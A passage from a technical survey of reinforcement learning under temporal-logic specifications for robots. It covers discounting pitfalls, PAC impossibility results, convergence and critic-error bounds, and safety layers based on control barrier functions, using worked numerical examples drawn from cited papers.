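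| Policy | Probability of success | Return at γ_F = 0.9999 | Return at γ_F = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, 8,000 steps | 100% | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Shortcut, 200 steps | 50% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

When γ_F is 0.9999, the value in the rover experiments, the shortcut has the higher return. The detour has the higher return only if γ_F^7800 is above 0.5, which requires γ_F to be above about 0.99991. To calculate that threshold, the designer would have to know how long the detour takes and how often the shortcut fails, which is what the robot is supposed to find out. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, how high the discount factor has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

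*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) shows the same effect on a small grid with traps, where a robot has to visit A and then B and each command works 80 percent of the time. The paper uses a single discount of 0.95. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.780 but has a discounted value of only 0.017, while a policy that succeeds with probability 0.675 has a value of 0.404. Dividing each value by the policy's success probability shows that the best policy's successes are discounted as if they took about 75 steps, compared with about 10 for the weaker policy.

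Changing the reward can't fix this if the reward is still a discounted sum that the designer chooses before knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot has two options. The first leads straight to the goal. The second leads to a waiting room, from which the robot moves on to the goal with a small probability at each step.

If the second option has zero probability of reaching the goal at each step, only the first option works, so the reward must give the first option a higher return by some margin. If that probability is instead tiny but positive, and the first option very rarely fails, the second option is better because it always reaches the goal eventually. But its discounted return hardly changes, since almost all the weight falls on steps the robot spends waiting, so the first option still has the higher return. The argument also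 holds for rewards that depend on the robot's entire history.

### Formulas that finitely many samples can settle

Perhaps some other learning algorithm could find a good policy for a formula without using a discounted reward. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which formulas allow a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a PAC algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows them in advance.

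They prove that such algorithms exist only for finitary formulas. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a trajectory always decide whether it holds. "Reach A within 300 steps and stay out of the crater for 900" is finitary, with H = 900, but ◇A and □¬crater are not.

The proof compares two worlds that look alike. In each, a rover is at a closed gate with two levers. Each pull of the good lever opens the gate with probability p, and each pull of the bad lever drops the rover into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The good lever is on the left in one world and on the right in the other. Any policy's probabilities of getting through the gate in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy does well in both.

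Until a pull has an effect, the rover has no evidence about which world it is in, and it can only guess. The chance that N pulls in a row do nothing is (1 − p)^N. An algorithm that fails with probability at most δ in both worlds therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, that is 22 pulls if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million, so no fixed number of pulls is enough for every p.

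The construction extends to every formula that isn't finitary. Each of these formulas has a pattern of labels that satisfies it if repeated forever, but a violation can still follow any finite number of repetitions. For □¬crater, the pattern is plain ground. For some other formulas, satisfaction and violation are swapped. Yang and colleagues put the repeating pattern on the states where the levers do nothing, so the first pull that has an effect determines whether the formula is satisfied.

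The argument does not apply to discounted returns because the two levers' returns barely differ. With p at one in a million and a discount of 0.9999, pulling the good lever forever has a return of about 0.01, and pulling the bad one has a return of 0. An algorithm that settles on the bad lever is within 0.01 of the best return, as its guarantee requires, but its probability of getting through the gate is 0 instead of 1. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) therefore treats automaton-based rewards with adjustable parameters as proxies, which match the formula only in a limit that training can't reach.

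Yang and colleagues also measured the effect on algorithms from three earlier papers. In the main test they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and gave each algorithm between 10 and 100,000 samples. For Q-learning with two discounts, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply as p fell.

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result for safety at about the same time. Their example amounts to a rover that starts on one ledge and can stay there or cross once to a second. One ledge is solid, and the other has a probability δ of crumbling at each step. A policy that is nearly perfect when one ledge is the solid one almost certainly fails when the other is. If δ is one in a million, a rover that stands on the bad ledge for 100,000 steps has a 90 percent chance of detecting nothing wrong.

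The bad ledge is certain to crumble eventually, and this matters because □¬crater has no time limit. On a mission of 1,000 steps, though, the ledge crumbles in only one run out of a thousand. The impossibility results depend on the infinite horizon, so a designer who can set a deadline for every part of the task avoids them, at least for robots with finitely many states and actions.

Another option is to assume that every possible transition in the robot's surroundings has a probability of at least p_min. If an action can leave a set of states, the chance that n tries all stay inside it is then at most (1 − p_min)^n. With a p_min of 0.01, 1,375 tries bring that chance below one in a million. The assumption fails on a continuous map, where every exact point has probability zero, so no positive p_min exists. Yang and colleagues also describe best-effort algorithms, which return a bound on how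 far from optimal their policy might be. The bound can be as large as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

### Setting the discount to 1

Since the trouble comes from discounting the steps before an accepting visit, one could set γ_F to 1 and keep only r_F, the discount at accepting states. Every run that satisfies the formula would then have a return of exactly 1, however long it took. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show what goes wrong. Most algorithms learn values from the Bellman equation, which says that a state's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of the states that follow. In their example, one action leads to an accepting state s₂ and another to a dead end s₃, and the robot stays forever in whichever it enters. The equations are

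V(s₂) = (1 − r_F) + r_F V(s₂) and V(s₃) = V(s₃)

The first equation has only one solution, V(s₂) = 1, but any number solves the second. If a program initially estimates the dead end's value as 2, no update will correct that estimate, and the robot will head there.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution if γ_F is below 1, or if the program holds the value at zero in every non-accepting group of states that the robot can't leave. A critic network starts from random weights, so its values for those states don't start at zero. Xuan and colleagues list the 2021 rover paper among those that allow a discount of 1, although the rover experiments used 0.9999.

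Starting from zero helps when the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed. For that case, Xuan and Wang (2024) prove in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* that repeated updates from zero converge to the right values even with γ_F = 1. For a model with ten non-accepting states outside the dead ends, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and r_F = 0.99, their worst-case bound guarantees that the error halves within about 8 trillion updates. Actual convergence may be far quicker.

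Choosing actions without a discount raises another difficulty, which Xuan and Wang's 2026 paper illustrates with a robot that can either stay put or attempt a crossing that succeeds half the time. The state's correct value is 0.5, but staying put always has the same value as the state, so any value of 0.5 or more satisfies the Bellman equation. Even at the correct value the two actions tie, and a robot that breaks the tie by staying never crosses. A discount below 1 breaks the tie in favour of crossing, because delaying the crossing then reduces its value.

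The solution is to use the discount only to find the states from which the current policy can't reach the goal. The program learns discounted values and picks out the states where they are practically zero. It fixes those states at zero, learns the undiscounted probabilities for the rest, and changes an action only if the new one is strictly better. On the grid with the traps, this found the policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.780 after seven improvements. The method needs a table of values, a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a threshold for "practically zero". The threshold must be below the smallest positive value, which again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

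*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) replaces the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an infinite run. A delay of 8,000 steps does not lower this average. But no single event changes the average either, so a reward without memory can't express a task like "visit the petrol station exactly once". The paper therefore adds a finite machine that records which transitions the robot has seen so far. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the robot has settled into a loop that satisfies the formula, as far as the record shows.

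One proof shows that policies with the highest average reward also have the highest probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. An algorithm can learn such a policy by solving discounted problems with discounts of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with increasing accuracy. From some round onwards every answer is optimal, but the user cannot tell when that round has been reached. The reward machine can also be exponentially large, and the proof covers only finite models.

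*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same kind of guarantee without rewards, by guessing p_min. In round k, its algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2^k and aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2^k. Eventually the assumption is correct and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so only optimal policies qualify. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the paper's lower bound on this gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which the permitted error doesn't reach until round 193.

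All of these guarantees are for finite models, but the rover and the robot arms move in continuous space. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example where a convergence guarantee for finite models fails in a continuous model, and restores the guarantee by adding an assumption about the model. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) notes that the strongest proofs rely heavily on the structure of discrete Markov chains and are hard to extend. In February 2026, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* still called guarantees for LTL in continuous state and action spaces an open problem.

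### Convergence with a table and with a network

Even if the discount ranks the policies correctly, training still has to find the best one. Q-learning that stores its values in a table converges to the correct values if the discount is below 1, the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The sum of the rates must be infinite, so that the estimates can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. A rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both conditions.

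Programs often violate the condition that learning rates shrink over time. Xuan and Wang's convergence theorem also requires this, but their grid experiment used a constant rate of 0.05. The estimates were off by up to 0.018, but the program still found the best policy.

With a function approximator, meeting all these conditions isn't enough. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a two-state example in the 1990s. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The approximator has one weight w. It estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. When the program visits the first state, it moves the estimate w towards the discounted estimate for the next state, γ · 2w. With learning rate α, the update is

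w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w(1 + α(2γ − 1))

If 2γ is greater than 1, w grows at every such update, because raising the first state's estimate toward its target raises the target by 2γ times as much. Starting from w = 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w passes 11,000 after 100 updates.

An update at the second state shrinks w, multiplying it by 1 − 4α(1 − γ). Canceling one update at the first state takes 24 of these updates at γ = 0.99 and about 2,400 at γ = 0.9999. A robot that follows the policy in one long run spends nearly all its time in the second state, so w would shrink to zero. But if the program samples both states equally often from a replay memory, w grows whenever γ is above 5/6.

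The problem arises when a program combines a function approximator, targets built from its own estimates, and data distributed differently from what the current policy would generate. DDPG, the algorithm used for the rover, combines all three. It computes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic, which slows the feedback between estimates and targets but does not remove it.

Convergence proofs exist for restricted cases. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning converges if the value estimate is linear in its weights, the policy is fixed, and the program samples states as often as the policy visits them. The resulting error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the approximator could achieve, a factor of 7 at γ = 0.99 and 71 at γ = 0.9999. In 2019 Qi Cai, Zhuoran Yang and others proved convergence for very wide two-layer neural networks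 whose weights stay close to their starting values. Neither result covers an actor and a critic that train together on a replay memory.

### What an error of 0.001 can cost

If training does settle down, the critic's values will still be slightly wrong. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than e, and that the robot always chooses the action that looks best. One action may look better than it is by γe and another worse by γe, so a single choice can cost up to 2γe. The same mistake can recur at every step, which gives the standard bound on the loss of return:

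loss ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, the bound is about 20. The rover's return can't exceed 1, so the bound does not exclude any policy, even one that never satisfies the formula. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.05 would require every estimate to be accurate to within 0.0000025. Xuan and Wang's grid had 60 states and used a table, and its errors of 0.018 would give a bound of 360.

An error of this size can leave the robot with no return at all, so the bound is not merely pessimistic. At γ = 0.9999, waiting for one step before setting off lowers the return by at most 0.0001. A critic that overrates waiting by 0.001 therefore makes waiting look better than moving. The robot is in the same position at the next step, so it waits again and never leaves. With a lower γ, each step of waiting would reduce the return by more and the mistake would be less likely, but the shortcut could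 then have a higher return than the detour.

The loss is also measured in return, so a separate argument is needed to convert it into a probability. For the task of reaching A, the return is never higher than the probability of success, so a policy with a true return of 0.95 reaches A at least 95 percent of the time. But a return of 0.45 could mean certain success after 8,000 steps or immediate success in 45 percent of runs, so a low return does not show that success is unlikely. In tasks with repeated visits, even a high return does not guarantee a high probability of success, because a robot can collect many accepting visits and then break the formula.

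The true return is the average over actual runs of the network. The critic's estimate can't replace it, because the critic might be wrong.

### States that training rarely visits

The bound assumes a limit on the critic's error in every state, but training reduces the average error over the states in the program's memory. An average error of 0.001 could mean an error of 0.001 in every remembered step, or no error in 99.9 percent of them and an error of 1 in the rest. In the second case, the large errors may be at the edge of the crater, where the rover seldom went.

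The average error can also change when the policy does. Suppose one in 10,000 steps in memory is on an icy slope, and the critic's estimates are off by 1 there and perfect elsewhere. The average error is 0.0001. If the estimates on the slope are too high, the improved policy will steer the robot toward it, and the robot may spend a tenth of its time there. The average error along the robot's new path is then 0.1, a thousand times higher, even though the critic hasn't changed.

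A robot that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose actions that the critic overrates. If ten actions are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest estimate is on average 0.015 too high. The critic is most likely to overrate the actions that appear least often in its training data. More exploration reduces the problem, but a continuous map always has unvisited points between the visited ones. Bounding the error at those points requires a limit on how fast both the true values and the network's output can change between points.

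### Changed ground and wrong labels

Everything so far assumes that the robot operates in the MDP it trained in. In practice, wheels wear down, sand shifts, and a simulator only approximates the real terrain. When a formula has an infinite horizon, even a small change in the transition probabilities can make a safe policy unsafe. Alur and colleagues show that a policy can satisfy a safety formula with probability 1 in one model and with probability 0 in another whose transition probabilities are almost the same. In the example with the ledges, the probabilities in the two worlds differ only by δ, which can be arbitrarily small.

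The change matters less in a finite mission. If it alters the outcome of each step with probability at most δ, the probability of any event within H steps changes by at most Hδ. If δ is one in 100,000 and the mission lasts 1,000 steps, the chance of falling into the crater rises by at most one percentage point. But it is hard to show that δ is this small, and on a new map it is usually much larger. The rover trained with mission-driven exploration, for example, did much worse on maps it had never seen.

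The theorems also take the labelling function as given. Yang and colleagues call it a classifier, and on a real robot it often is one, such as a network that detects craters in camera images. Suppose this detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm at each step. A single false "crater" label sends the rover's automaton to its sink, so 63 percent of safe 1,000-step runs would end up there. During training, the rover would lose all later rewards in those runs without having done anything it could learn to avoid.

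Missed craters are more dangerous than false alarms, especially if the detector always misses the same ones. If the detector misses a shaded stretch of the rim, the shortest route to B may lead across it. The optimal policy for the detector's labels would then take that route, and better training would make the network more likely to find it. The measured success rate could still be 100 percent if the same detector supplies the labels for the test. A designer can catch the error by scoring the test runs with labels from another source, such as a surveyed map.

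If the labels are wrong with probability at most η at each step of the finished policy's runs, the true success rate over H steps is at most Hη below the measured one. The detector's accuracy on a general collection of images doesn't give η, because training may push the policy toward places where the detector fails.

### Evidence about a network that no theorem covers

A network can be safe without any of these proofs. The impossibility results show that every algorithm fails in some world, but the worlds in the proofs have levers that almost never do anything. Most robots get quicker feedback than that. If p is 0.1, a few dozen pulls are enough to tell the levers apart.

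Palasamudram and colleagues found that their algorithm reached good policies long before it could prove they were good. They ran it ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, and the quality of its policies stopped changing at a median of round 2. On one benchmark, a model of philosophers who share forks at a dinner table, the proved lower and upper bounds on the success probability only began to converge around round 16, so the program had an optimal policy for about 14 rounds without a proof that it was optimal.

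Counting how often the trained network satisfies the formula in test runs gives a statistical bound on its failure rate, as with the rover's 200 runs. This bound does not depend on the first three steps of the argument, so it requires no assumption about the discount, the convergence of training or the accuracy of the critic. It still depends on the fourth step, because the labels must be correct and the test conditions realistic.

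The bound also fails if the developers use the same runs to choose the network. Suppose they train ten networks, each of which fails 1.5 percent of the time, and test each one 200 times. The chance that at least one of the ten passes without a failure is 39 percent. If the developers keep a network that passed and report its 200 successes, they overstate the evidence. They need to test the chosen network on a fresh set of runs, and to do so again after any further training. A certificate computed from the network's weights and a model of the robot would also cover untested states, as long as the model is right.

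## Mobile robots whose unsafe actions are corrected by barrier functions

Software can keep a robot within a safety rule, whatever its network has learned, by checking each action against a model of the robot's motion and changing any that would break the rule. For robots that move in continuous space, this software often uses a control barrier function. The hot dog robots of 2019 used such software to avoid trap states. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) developed the method on a simpler robot, a simulated vehicle in a channel. Later papers extended it to robots whose motion is partly unknown and to tasks with deadlines.

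### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the rover, h could be the distance from the crater's rim. The method applies to robots whose motion has the form

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a

where ṡ is the rate of change of the state, f(s) is how the state changes without any action, and g(s) is the effect of the action a. Every action must then meet the condition

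dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some constant α > 0. The safety margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. Under this condition, e^{αt}h never decreases, because its derivative is e^{αt}(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−αt}, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there.

The proof concerns only the action that the robot executes, so it holds however well the network was trained, even if its weights are random. It requires that f and g are correct, that the state is measured accurately, and that the software finds an action that meets the condition every time. It covers only the safety half of a formula like the rover's.

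### The smallest change to an action

For example, a robot may drive along a line towards a wall at x = 10 metres, with its velocity as the action, so ẋ = a. With h = 10 − x, the derivative dh/dt is −a, and the condition becomes a ≤ α(10 − x). For α = 0.5 per second, this limits the robot's speed towards the wall to 3 metres per second at a distance of 6 metres and 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre.

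When the network proposes an action a_RL, a small quadratic program finds the closest permitted one:

minimise (a − a_RL)² subject to a ≤ 0.5(10 − x)

If the network outputs 2 metres per second at a distance of 6 metres, the program leaves the action unchanged. At 1 metre, it reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second, a correction of −1.5. A robot with several motors and several barriers needs a larger program of the same type. Its constraints stay linear because the equations of motion are linear in the action, so standard solvers are fast enough to run at every step.

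The proof assumes that the controller updates the action continuously, but a real controller holds each action for a short time. With α = 5, the speed limit 1 metre from the wall is 5 metres per second. A robot that holds this speed for a quarter of a second travels 1.25 metres and hits the wall. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liu, Nishioka and Belta, 2021) avoids this problem by stating the condition for whole time steps, as h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α)h(s_t), with α between 0 and 1.

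### Robots with momentum

Most robots can't change their velocity instantly. If the action is an acceleration, then dh/dt = −v, where v is the velocity, and the action doesn't appear in the condition at all. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safe-Critical Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic*, differentiate h until the action does appear. (The paper also circulated as *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, the source of the rover that visits ten spots in order.) For the wall, the new condition is

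d²h/dt² + k₁ dh/dt + k₀h ≥ 0, or a ≤ k₀(10 − x) − k₁v

According to their theorem, a robot that starts anywhere in the safe set stays there if k₀ and k₁ make the corresponding linear system stable, but stability isn't enough. For example, the system is stable with k₀ = 1 and k₁ = 2. Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 3 metres per second, and meets the condition with equality. Its margin is then (2 − t)e^{−t}, which reaches zero after two seconds. With k₀ = 2.25 and k₁ = 3, the margin is 2e^{−1.5t} and the robot never touches the wall. The constants therefore have to suit the robot's initial speed as well as its position.

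The second choice of constants requires the robot to begin by braking at 4.5 metres per second squared. A robot that can brake only at 2 needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the software does, and the quadratic program has no solution. To get an action anyway, designers add a slack variable ε ≥ 0, which relaxes the condition at a high price K. For the robot that controls its velocity, the program becomes

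minimise (a − a_RL)² + Kε subject to dh/dt + αh + ε ≥ 0

If ε is zero throughout the run, the original proof applies. Otherwise, the same calculation shows only that h stays above −ε_max/α, where ε_max is the largest slack the program used. With ε_max = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the robot could end up 40 centimetres beyond the wall. The designer can't determine ε_max from the program before the run.

The objective printed in Cai and Vasile's paper measures the size of the final action instead of the size of the correction. This is presumably a misprint, because minimizing that objective would stop the robot wherever standing still is safe.

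### From the automaton's sink to a safe set

In the rover's automaton, every arrow into the sink q₃ is labelled "crater". The software must keep the condition on each of these arrows false to keep the automaton out of the sink. Li and Belta do this by converting the negation of each condition into a barrier function. If the condition is "inside a circle of radius r", the barrier function is the distance to the centre minus r.

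The barriers change with the automaton's state. Adding the clause (¬B) U A to the rover's formula, which forbids visiting B before A, adds another arrow, labeled "B", from q₀ to the sink. Until the rover reaches A, the software enforces barriers around both the crater and B. It then drops the barrier around B because the rover has to go there next.

A barrier can also take effect partway through a run. Under the rule "after visiting A, never enter C", the barrier around C applies only once the robot reaches A. The safety proof holds for the rest of the run only if the robot is outside C at that moment and, if it has momentum, is moving slowly enough to stay out.

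Li and Belta's formula is wrong for rules that contain "or". For example, a drone might have to stay either below 1 metre or outside a zone. At a height of 3 metres and 5 metres from the zone, its margins are −2 and 5, so it satisfies the rule. The software should protect the larger margin, but the formula as written picks the smaller one, which would force the drone to descend unnecessarily. The error doesn't affect their channel example, because the robot there must respect both of the channel's straight edges.

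The robot had to visit goal 1 or goal 2, then goal 3, and stay in the channel until it reached goal 3. Its actions were forward speed and turning rate, and the software had an exact model of how they moved the robot. Because turning doesn't immediately move the robot's centre sideways, the model tracked a point slightly ahead of the centre, which both actions could move. Two obstacles moved near the channel. There was no model of their motion, so no barrier function kept the robot away from them, and it only earned more reward for keeping its distance.

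The barriers kept the robot in the channel throughout training, but none of them covered the moving obstacles. Robots without barriers stayed further from these obstacles because they could leave the channel to avoid them.

Li and Belta then tested each policy in 20 trials with the barriers switched on. The policies trained with barriers succeeded more often. Some of the others had learned to take a path outside the channel, and in the tests they got stuck at the channel's edge.

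A robot that combined barriers with a simple rule pulling it towards the nearest goal also got stuck when that goal was outside the channel. With a trained network added, the robot learned to turn back and go to the other goal, so the network was still needed for the liveness half of the task.

### Learning the unknown part of the motion

Cai and Vasile consider robots whose motion is only partly known:

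ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

The software is given f and g but has to estimate d, which could be the sideways pull of a slope on the rover. It estimates d from measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a predicted value μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state s. The prediction depends on a kernel, a function that specifies how similar d should be at two different states.

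For example, suppose the kernel is e^{−r²/2}, where r is the distance in metres, and the robot measures a drift of 0.5 metres per second at one point, with a measurement error of about 0.1. At that point the Gaussian process predicts 0.495 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One metre away it predicts 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three metres away, the measurement makes almost no difference, and the prediction is about 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

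The quadratic program then accounts for every drift within k_δ standard deviations of the prediction. Suppose the predicted drift near the wall is 0.1 metres per second towards it, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. For k_δ = 2.6, the worst drift is 0.1 + 2.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 metres per second, and the speed limit at 1 metre falls from 0.5 to 0.27 metres per second. As the robot collects more measurements, σ shrinks and the limit rises.

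Cai and Vasile state that d lies within this band with probability at least (1 − δ)^n, where n is the number of state variables. They conclude that the robot stays in the safe set with at least the same probability. For δ = 0.01 and n = 4, this lower bound is about 0.96.

### One state or every state on the path

To keep the robot safe for a whole run, the band has to contain d at every state the robot visits. The 2021 proposition gives a probability for d(s), but it is unclear whether this applies to a single state s or to all states together. If it applies to a single state, the conclusion about the safe set doesn't follow. For example, if a run crosses 50 areas with independent prediction errors, and d has a 96 percent chance of staying within the band in each area, it has only a 13 percent chance of staying within the band in all 50.

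The figure of 0.96 is no longer proven, but 87 percent of runs wouldn't necessarily end in a collision. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so the robot may cross far fewer than 50 independent areas. An error on open ground also does no harm, because the barrier isn't limiting the robot there.

If the proposition refers to all states together, the band has to be wider. Cai and Vasile call k_δ a design parameter and give no formula for it. For the bound itself they refer to work by Niranjan Srinivas and others on Gaussian processes. In the conference version of that work, Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, prove a bound that holds for N states at once and after every measurement. It assumes that the unknown function really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. After t measurements, the multiplier can be

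k = √( 2 log( Nπ²t² / (6δ) ) )

A grid with 100 values for each of four state variables has 100 million states. With δ = 0.01 and 5,000 measurements, the multiplier k is 9.0, compared with 2.6 for a single state. In the wall example, this lowers the speed limit at 1 metre from 0.27 to −0.05, so the robot would have to back away.

Even this bound covers only the grid points. Srinivas and colleagues point out that their lemma fails when there are infinitely many states, so on a continuous map the designer also needs a limit on how much d can change between grid points. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives a bound for all states from such a limit. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) had already aimed to relax the strict assumptions behind earlier bounds.

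Cai and Vasile instead assume that a certain norm of d, which measures its complexity, is finite, but they don't give a value for it. According to *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, assumptions of this type are hard to interpret, and users usually have to estimate the constants by rules of thumb. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) found that practitioners often replace rigorous bounds that are too conservative to use with heuristics, which breaks the theoretical guarantees. They propose tighter bounds that a program can compute.

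The 2021 claim also multiplies the probabilities for the n state variables, which assumes that their errors are independent. This is less of a problem, because without that assumption, subtracting the four chances of failure from 1 still gives 0.96 for δ = 0.01 and n = 4.

Liu and colleagues make a more modest claim for a similar method. They learn the robot's motion with two neural networks, estimate the uncertainty by randomly switching off some of the networks' units, and require the barrier condition to hold with a margin of three standard deviations. They state that this can improve safety but doesn't fully guarantee it, because the learned model may be biased and the error may exceed the margin.

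### The 2021 experiments

Cai and Vasile tested their method in simulation on a cart-pole, a pendulum, a car-like robot among obstacles and the Mars rover. They deliberately made the physical constants in the software's models wrong by 30 percent for the cart-pole, 40 percent for the pendulum and 25 percent for the car.

These errors violate the theorem's assumption that g, the effect of the action, is known exactly. One of the wrong constants in the car's model multiplies the acceleration command. If the network commands braking at 4 metres per second squared, the model is off by about 1, and if the network doesn't command braking, this error is zero. The unknown part d(s) can't represent such an error because it depends only on the state, not on the action.

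Cai and Vasile report that the full method, which also penalises the network whenever the software corrects it, kept the robots safe during training. Without this penalty, the cart-pole broke its limits more easily because the network kept steering it to the edge of the safe set. They measured safety as the share of training episodes without a violation, over ten training runs per task, but published the results only as charts.

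The charts are the main evidence for safety during training because the proof has gaps. Even without those gaps, the theorem would provide only a weak guarantee. With a 4 percent chance of failure per episode, the rover would have entered the crater in about 800 of its 20,000 training episodes.

The correction also takes time to compute. Training the rover on its endless tour took 40.4 hours with the safety layer and 22.7 hours without it.

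The formula for that tour doesn't enforce the order the paper describes, in which the rover visits targets 1 to 10, returns to the start and repeats. The formula has the form □(◇V₁ ∧ ◇(V₂ ∧ ◇(V₃ ∧ …))), and any rover that keeps visiting all the targets forever satisfies it, even one that always visits them in reverse order. From any moment on, such a rover will eventually reach V₂, later V₃, and so on. This flaw doesn't affect the barriers around the crater.

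### Moving chargers and deadlines

Barriers can also enforce tasks with deadlines, since these tasks are safety properties. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses barriers for robots that must reach moving targets on time while they learn another task. For example, a drone might earn rewards for watching an area but also have to visit a charger on a moving vehicle every 90 steps.

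The barrier here is the robot's spare time. For one target it is

b = τ − (D + v_target τ) / (u_max − d_max)

where τ is the time left, D is the distance to the target and v_target is the target's top speed. The robot's own top speed is u_max, and d_max is the strongest disturbance, such as wind. The formula assumes that the target moves directly away for all of the remaining time, and that the wind always blows against the robot.

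Suppose a charger is 40 metres away and can move at 1 metre per second. The robot can fly at 5 metres per second, wind can slow it by up to 1 metre per second, and it has 30 seconds left. The worst-case distance is 40 + 30 = 70 metres, which takes 17.5 seconds at 4 metres per second, so b is 30 − 17.5 = 12.5 seconds. If the robot stays 40 metres from the charger, b reaches zero when 13.3 seconds are left, and the robot must then fly straight to the charger at full speed.

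When there are several targets, a planning algorithm first finds an order in which the robot can meet all the deadlines. The software then computes the spare time for each target, allowing for worst-case travel between targets, and uses the smallest value as the barrier. Yüksel and colleagues call this a sequential control barrier function. If either of two chargers would do, the software can switch to the one that leaves more spare time. Once no targets remain, the software stops correcting the network.

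The quadratic program enforces db/dt ≥ −γb with the smallest possible correction, where γ plays the role of α, and includes a slack variable ε. By the theorem, b never falls below −ε/γ, which Yüksel and colleagues interpret as arriving at most ε/γ time steps late. With γ = 0.1, a slack of 0.5 would allow a delay of 5 steps. Because ε is recomputed at every step, the bound for a whole run depends on its largest value, which has no limit set in advance.

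The proof also leaves out the wind, which the formula for b allows for but the constraint on db/dt doesn't. In the example, a wind of 1 metre per second away from the charger lowers db/dt by 0.25, so b can fall to −0.25/γ even with zero slack. With γ = 0.1, b can reach −2.5 seconds, which leaves the robot 10 metres from the charger at the deadline. If the charger keeps retreating, the robot needs another 3.3 seconds to reach it. Tightening the constraint by 0.25 would fix this.

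In the experiments, a simulated robot learned to reach and monitor a goal region, using SAC, in episodes of 300 steps. The deadlines applied from the first episode, when the network was still untrained:

| Task during training | Episodes that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
| Visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | 99.56% |
| Stay at two randomly moving targets for 10 steps each within set windows, and visit a charger in every window of 110 steps | 95.2% |

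At these rates, the robot failed the first task about once in 227 episodes and the second once in 21. Yüksel and colleagues report that the failures were mainly late arrivals, and attribute them to the robot's speed limit, which sometimes made slack necessary. But with no wind and continuous updates, a robot with spare time can always meet the condition for a single target by flying straight at it. The delays therefore probably began with the wind, the discrete time steps or a change of target, after which the robot couldn't fly fast enough to catch up.

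They describe a late arrival as an extended deadline, but a drone whose battery lasts exactly 90 steps can't extend its deadline. Its designer could require a visit every 80 steps instead, but choosing that number requires knowing the longest possible delay, which the theorem doesn't provide before the run.

The deadlines also reduced the reward. An unconstrained robot earned the most over ten training runs because it never had to leave the goal region. The robot with the first task earned less, and the robot with the second task earned the least.

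All of this assumes a robot with single-integrator dynamics, whose action is its velocity, so it can immediately move in any direction. A car that faces away from the charger has to turn around first. If turning takes 6 seconds and b is 4 seconds, the car will miss the deadline in the worst case, even though the barrier still indicates time to spare. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the turning time to the formula, but consider a full analysis of such robots beyond the scope of their paper.

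### What the network learns from a corrected action

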